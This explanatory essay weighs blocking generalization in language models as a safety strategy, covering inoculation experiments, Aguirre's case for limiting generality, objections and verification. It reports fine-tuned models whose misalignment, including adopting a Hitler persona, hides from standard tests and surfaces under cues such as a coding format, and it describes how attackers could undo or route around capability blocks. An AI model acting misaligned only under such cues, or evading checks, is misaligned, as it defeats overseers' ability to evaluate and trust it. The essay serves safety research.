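An inoculated model may have learned to behave badly under certain conditions. Tan and colleagues noticed that some instructions could still bring out the misalignment, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily this happens. One of its datasets included 90 harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to a prompt in the training format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but restoring the inoculation instruction raised it to nearly 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led models to give the name Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

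The educational control from the first experiments had the same flaw. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching seemed well behaved on ordinary questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as class material, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o.

Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment from standard tests. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues did not test the data selected by Kaczér and colleagues, but a low rate of misaligned answers to standard questions is not enough to show that a learned behaviour has not spread. Similarly, a developer who tested a blocked capability only with ordinary prompts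 could not be sure that the block had worked.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair for inoculated models. The repair restores the inoculation instruction and trains the model to answer as it would have without that instruction. This addresses known cues, but a developer would have to find any other cues that trigger the behaviour.

Later training on good examples weakens the hidden behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding cue. However, such repairs are easy to reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models when answer lengths were matched. Differences in length largely explained why a few good examples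 had at first seemed to realign models almost immediately. Unlike models that lack a withheld subject, these models had the relevant abilities throughout, and further training changed only when they used them.

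## Arguments about which dangers the strategy would reduce

Blocking generalization is worth its drawbacks only if it makes a model less dangerous. Nobody has tested directly whether it does, because nobody has built a capable language model that only memorizes. The case for the strategy is an argument about which abilities a dangerous act requires, and existing experiments provide evidence about some steps of that argument.

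### The case for limiting generality

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general but passive. Aguirre argues that the most serious risks come from systems high in all three, and that governments should stop companies from building them.

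Part of his argument is about predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it never does anything except play chess. People can't even predict what kinds of things a general system will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

The same reasoning can support blocking generalization:

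1. To cause a catastrophe on its own, an AI system would probably need a new plan. It would have to carry out that plan in unfamiliar surroundings and adapt when people tried to stop it.
2. All of this requires correct performance on cases that were not in the training data.
3. A system that cannot generalize therefore could not do it, whatever its goals were.

If this is right, developers could make a system safe without first solving alignment. That matters because, according to Aguirre, nobody knows how to make an advanced AI reliably care about what people want. Developers also wouldn't have to list every dangerous ability in advance, which filtering data requires.

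Aguirre expects that limiting generality would sacrifice only modest benefits, since some of the most capable systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He also argues that it is safer to err on the side of waiting, because people can still build more general systems later, once they know how to do it safely, but may be unable to undo the effects of building them too early.

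However, Aguirre proposes caps on computing power and strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, rather than blocking generalization. The narrow tools he recommends generalize very well within their fields. They are safer because their scope is limited, and making a system memorize would be a much cruder way to limit that scope.

Some of his footnotes identify problems with relying on narrow systems. He thinks an expert virology system should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive, so a narrow scope doesn't make a system safe when its subject is dangerous. He also notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but a car needs to know a lot about the world to drive reliably enough. He warns that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, which could make it difficult to build a highly intelligent system that stays narrow.

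### What each danger requires

The strategy offers the least protection against dangerous instructions that are already in the training data. If the data includes a recipe for a nerve agent, a memorizing model may be able to reproduce it, and training that favours memorization could make the copy more exact. A model that only memorized might not produce the recipe when the request is worded unfamiliarly, so a user might have to guess how the original document begins. This is a weak obstacle, because a program can try thousands of openings. The developer could filter the recipe out of the data, but then the protection would come from the filter rather than from blocking generalization.

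The strategy should most reduce the danger that a model will invent new methods. A model that could only repeat known methods would fail whenever an attack had to be adapted to a new target. Two weaker systems similarly failed to adapt a published formula in a physics test by Chandra and colleagues.

Blocking generalization might not prevent a model from making dangerous discoveries where trial and error takes little effort. Programs called fuzzers, for example, find security flaws by feeding software many random inputs, without understanding how the software works. A memorizing model that can start a fuzzer could therefore find a previously unknown flaw. Trial and error would help much less with a new pathogen, because each test takes laboratory work.

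Autonomous action should also become much harder, because long tasks leave little room for failure. Aguirre points out that a 20-step task needs each step to be about 97% reliable just to succeed half the time. Suppose a memorizing agent is 97% reliable on 18 familiar steps but only 10% reliable on two unfamiliar ones. Its chance of finishing is

0.97¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170. But some harmful actions only need repetition. Ordinary computer worms spread by running the same code on every machine they reach. A memorizing agent might also cause more accidents than a general one, if it took a wrong action in an unfamiliar situation when it should have stopped.

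Blocking generalization would only partly reduce the danger of a model helping a skilled user, because the user can do the generalizing. Aguirre observes that a person with enough money could hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find and persuade them. A general model could replace the whole team, whereas a memorizing model could replace only the team's reference library. That would be of little use to a novice but could help a chemist who knows how to adapt a standard procedure. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite weakness, because they could reason but lacked the facts. Nobody has measured how much a memorizing model would help an expert, so the size of this danger is a matter of judgment.

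### Objections that experiments support

#### Combining permitted knowledge

A developer might block generalization in only one subject. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may then rebuild the missing ability from its other knowledge, a problem they call compositional generalization. For example, if a withheld procedure follows from three facts in ordinary textbooks, a model that knows those facts and reasons well could work it out.

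Experiments support a weaker version of this objection. Marosi and Antal's chess model learned from other positions how to choose among legal replies to check, but it did not properly learn that it had to respond to check. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned composite parity with the help of simpler tasks, but they also trained on composite examples. Permitted knowledge can evidently supply part of a missing ability and make the rest easier to learn. Neither experiment shows a model assembling a complete dangerous ability from harmless parts.

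The best reply is to add a safeguard outside the model. Siddiqui and colleagues think such safeguards suit this problem best, since a filter on the model's answers can reject a dangerous answer however the model arrived at it. The filter works only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

The objection does not apply to a model that cannot generalize at all, but such a model would be nearly useless.

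#### Prompts and tools

Users can supply missing knowledge in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with their abstracts. A model with web search can find it without the user's help. A model that only memorizes probably couldn't apply what it found, but a model blocked from generalizing in only one subject could.

Developers can restrict which tools a model uses and when. Siddiqui and colleagues describe one method, information-flow control, which labels every piece of information entering the system, for example by how trustworthy it is. The labels carry over to any output that depends on that information, and fixed rules determine which outputs may trigger an action such as a bank transfer. These rules work the same way however well the model generalizes. But they depend on accurate labels, and tracking how each input affects the output can take more computation than producing the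 answer.

Tools can also supply the generalization that a model lacks. Aguirre suggests combining several limited components, none of them close to general intelligence, into a highly general and capable system. He wants people to monitor how the components work together. Someone with no interest in oversight could use the same approach to get around a block, most simply by connecting the blocked model to one that generalizes.

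#### Models that already generalize

An attacker could also use another model instead of the blocked one, since strong general models such as GPT-6 Astra already exist. The attacker might also use these models as teachers for the blocked model, as Singh and colleagues used a related network in their distillation experiments.

Supporters can reply that the strategy is meant for future systems. It can't remove abilities that are already available, but it might prevent more dangerous ones. Aguirre takes a similar view of his own proposal and thinks that tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025 are probably manageable.

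Siddiqui and colleagues answer a related objection, that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove the hazardous parts without damaging general reasoning. They say that imperfect removal is still worthwhile, because most realistic attackers have limited resources and making an attack require more will stop many of them.

The strength of this argument depends on how much harder blocking makes an attack. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted long retraining, but changing the loss function or the learning rate undid several blocks in small networks. An attacker would need access to the weights and suitable training data, but not much money.

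### Objections that rest on judgment

#### Safety training has to generalize

Developers can't show a model every harmful request it will receive. In the most common method, people rate a limited number of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings and then scores many more answers. Training pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. Both models have to generalize, the reward model from the ratings to new answers and the main model from its training to new requests. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the reward model may already fail to capture people's preferences in situations the ratings didn't cover.

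A model that only memorized would refuse the harmful requests in its training set but might answer the same requests if they were reworded. Filtering training data could cause a similar problem. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an argument that if a model never sees examples of an unwanted ability, its internal representation of the subject may be too poorly developed for later training to control.

If blocking generalization leaves a model unable to invent weapons or carry out long autonomous plans, the model doesn't need to refuse those requests. Refusals matter most for dangerous instructions that the model has memorized, which it could still repeat. The developer would need an outside filter for those instructions, and the filter would have to generalize to recognize them in new wording. A small, separate classifier could do this without making the main model more capable.

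A partial block is harder to assess because it might weaken safety training more than it weakens dangerous abilities. In Hernandez and colleagues' models, training on repeated data damaged copying much more than ordinary prediction, so a developer can't assume that all abilities weaken together. Nobody has trained a memorizing language model to refuse requests, so any claim about how its refusals would generalize is an inference.

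#### Developers gain by removing the block

A developer that blocks generalization gives up most of what makes its product valuable. Aguirre explains that a company with a general system can enter every market at once, and he estimates that it could capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. Competition adds to the pressure to build general systems, because if one company or country commits to building them, the others feel they can't stop.

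The developer already has the weights, the training data and the computers, so it could also easily remove the block. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

Aguirre proposes to change developers' incentives by making companies liable for any harm done by a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, even if they had not been careless. Companies could avoid this strict liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive. He defines a weak system as one that performs worse than a human expert at its intended tasks, and a memorizing model would often fit this definition.

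This could give a company a financial reason to keep a block in place. It would also give the company a reason to make a general model look weak, so courts or regulators would need a way to check what the model can actually do.

### Verification

A held-out test measures how often a model succeeds on a particular kind of question, asked in a particular way. Suppose a model fails all 300 new questions on such a test. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

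That may not be low enough. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would fail all 300 questions in about one test out of five. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts with the same model would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. For tasks such as breaking into a computer, where success is easy to recognize, the attacker could discard the failures.

The tester also needs to know what was in the training data. In Tian and colleagues' addition networks, held-out accuracy depended on whether mirror pairs were split between the two halves of the table. Near-copies of a test question are much harder to find in a collection of trillions of tokens. An outside inspector without access to the data couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from generalization or from a near-copy.

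Low scores can be misleading too. A test may be too small, like Barron and White's four-question test, or it may omit the conditions under which an ability appears, such as the coding cue that revealed hidden misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, so such errors alone do not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Excellent performance on one kind of task is equally weak evidence of broad ability.

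Marosi and Antal found that a low score is a poor guide to how easily an ability comes back, so a relearning test is more informative. But relearning tests only cover subjects the tester thinks of, so someone has to list the dangers in advance, and avoiding that is one of the strategy's main attractions.

#### Looking inside the model

Measures of a network's internals might reveal a rule before it affects test scores, but none is ready for this use. Nanda and colleagues had to know the finished circuit first, the evidence for the OLMoE routing measures is thin, and Kazanskii's measure of dimensionality changes too early to show when a network will generalize.

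Such measures are better for confirming an ability than for ruling it out. A working circuit is strong evidence that the model can generalize, but an inspector who finds none may have looked in the wrong place, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that a model can produce the same behaviour through different features.

Inspectors could also check how the developer trained the model. Aguirre describes attested training, in which the hardware helps produce cryptographic proof that a developer used a particular program, dataset and amount of computing. This proof could confirm that a developer applied a block and stopped training when it said it would. It would not show that the block worked, or that nobody had later trained a copy of the model on computers without this hardware.

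Aguirre wants limits on autonomous systems to come with a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Held-out tests can estimate this probability only for the questions and conditions they sample. Formal proofs could provide a better reason to believe the number. Developers can currently prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI tools will extend this to much more complex ones.

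#### Writing the limit into law

A proposed US law shows how hard it is to define a prohibited ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, argues that the ban would already cover today's leading models, based on how the sponsors describe them. A broad reading of "could lead to" might even cover generalization.

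The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The definition includes systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" those abilities. An inspector would therefore have to try removing a model's block, because a poor score on a held-out test would not be enough to show that the model was legal.
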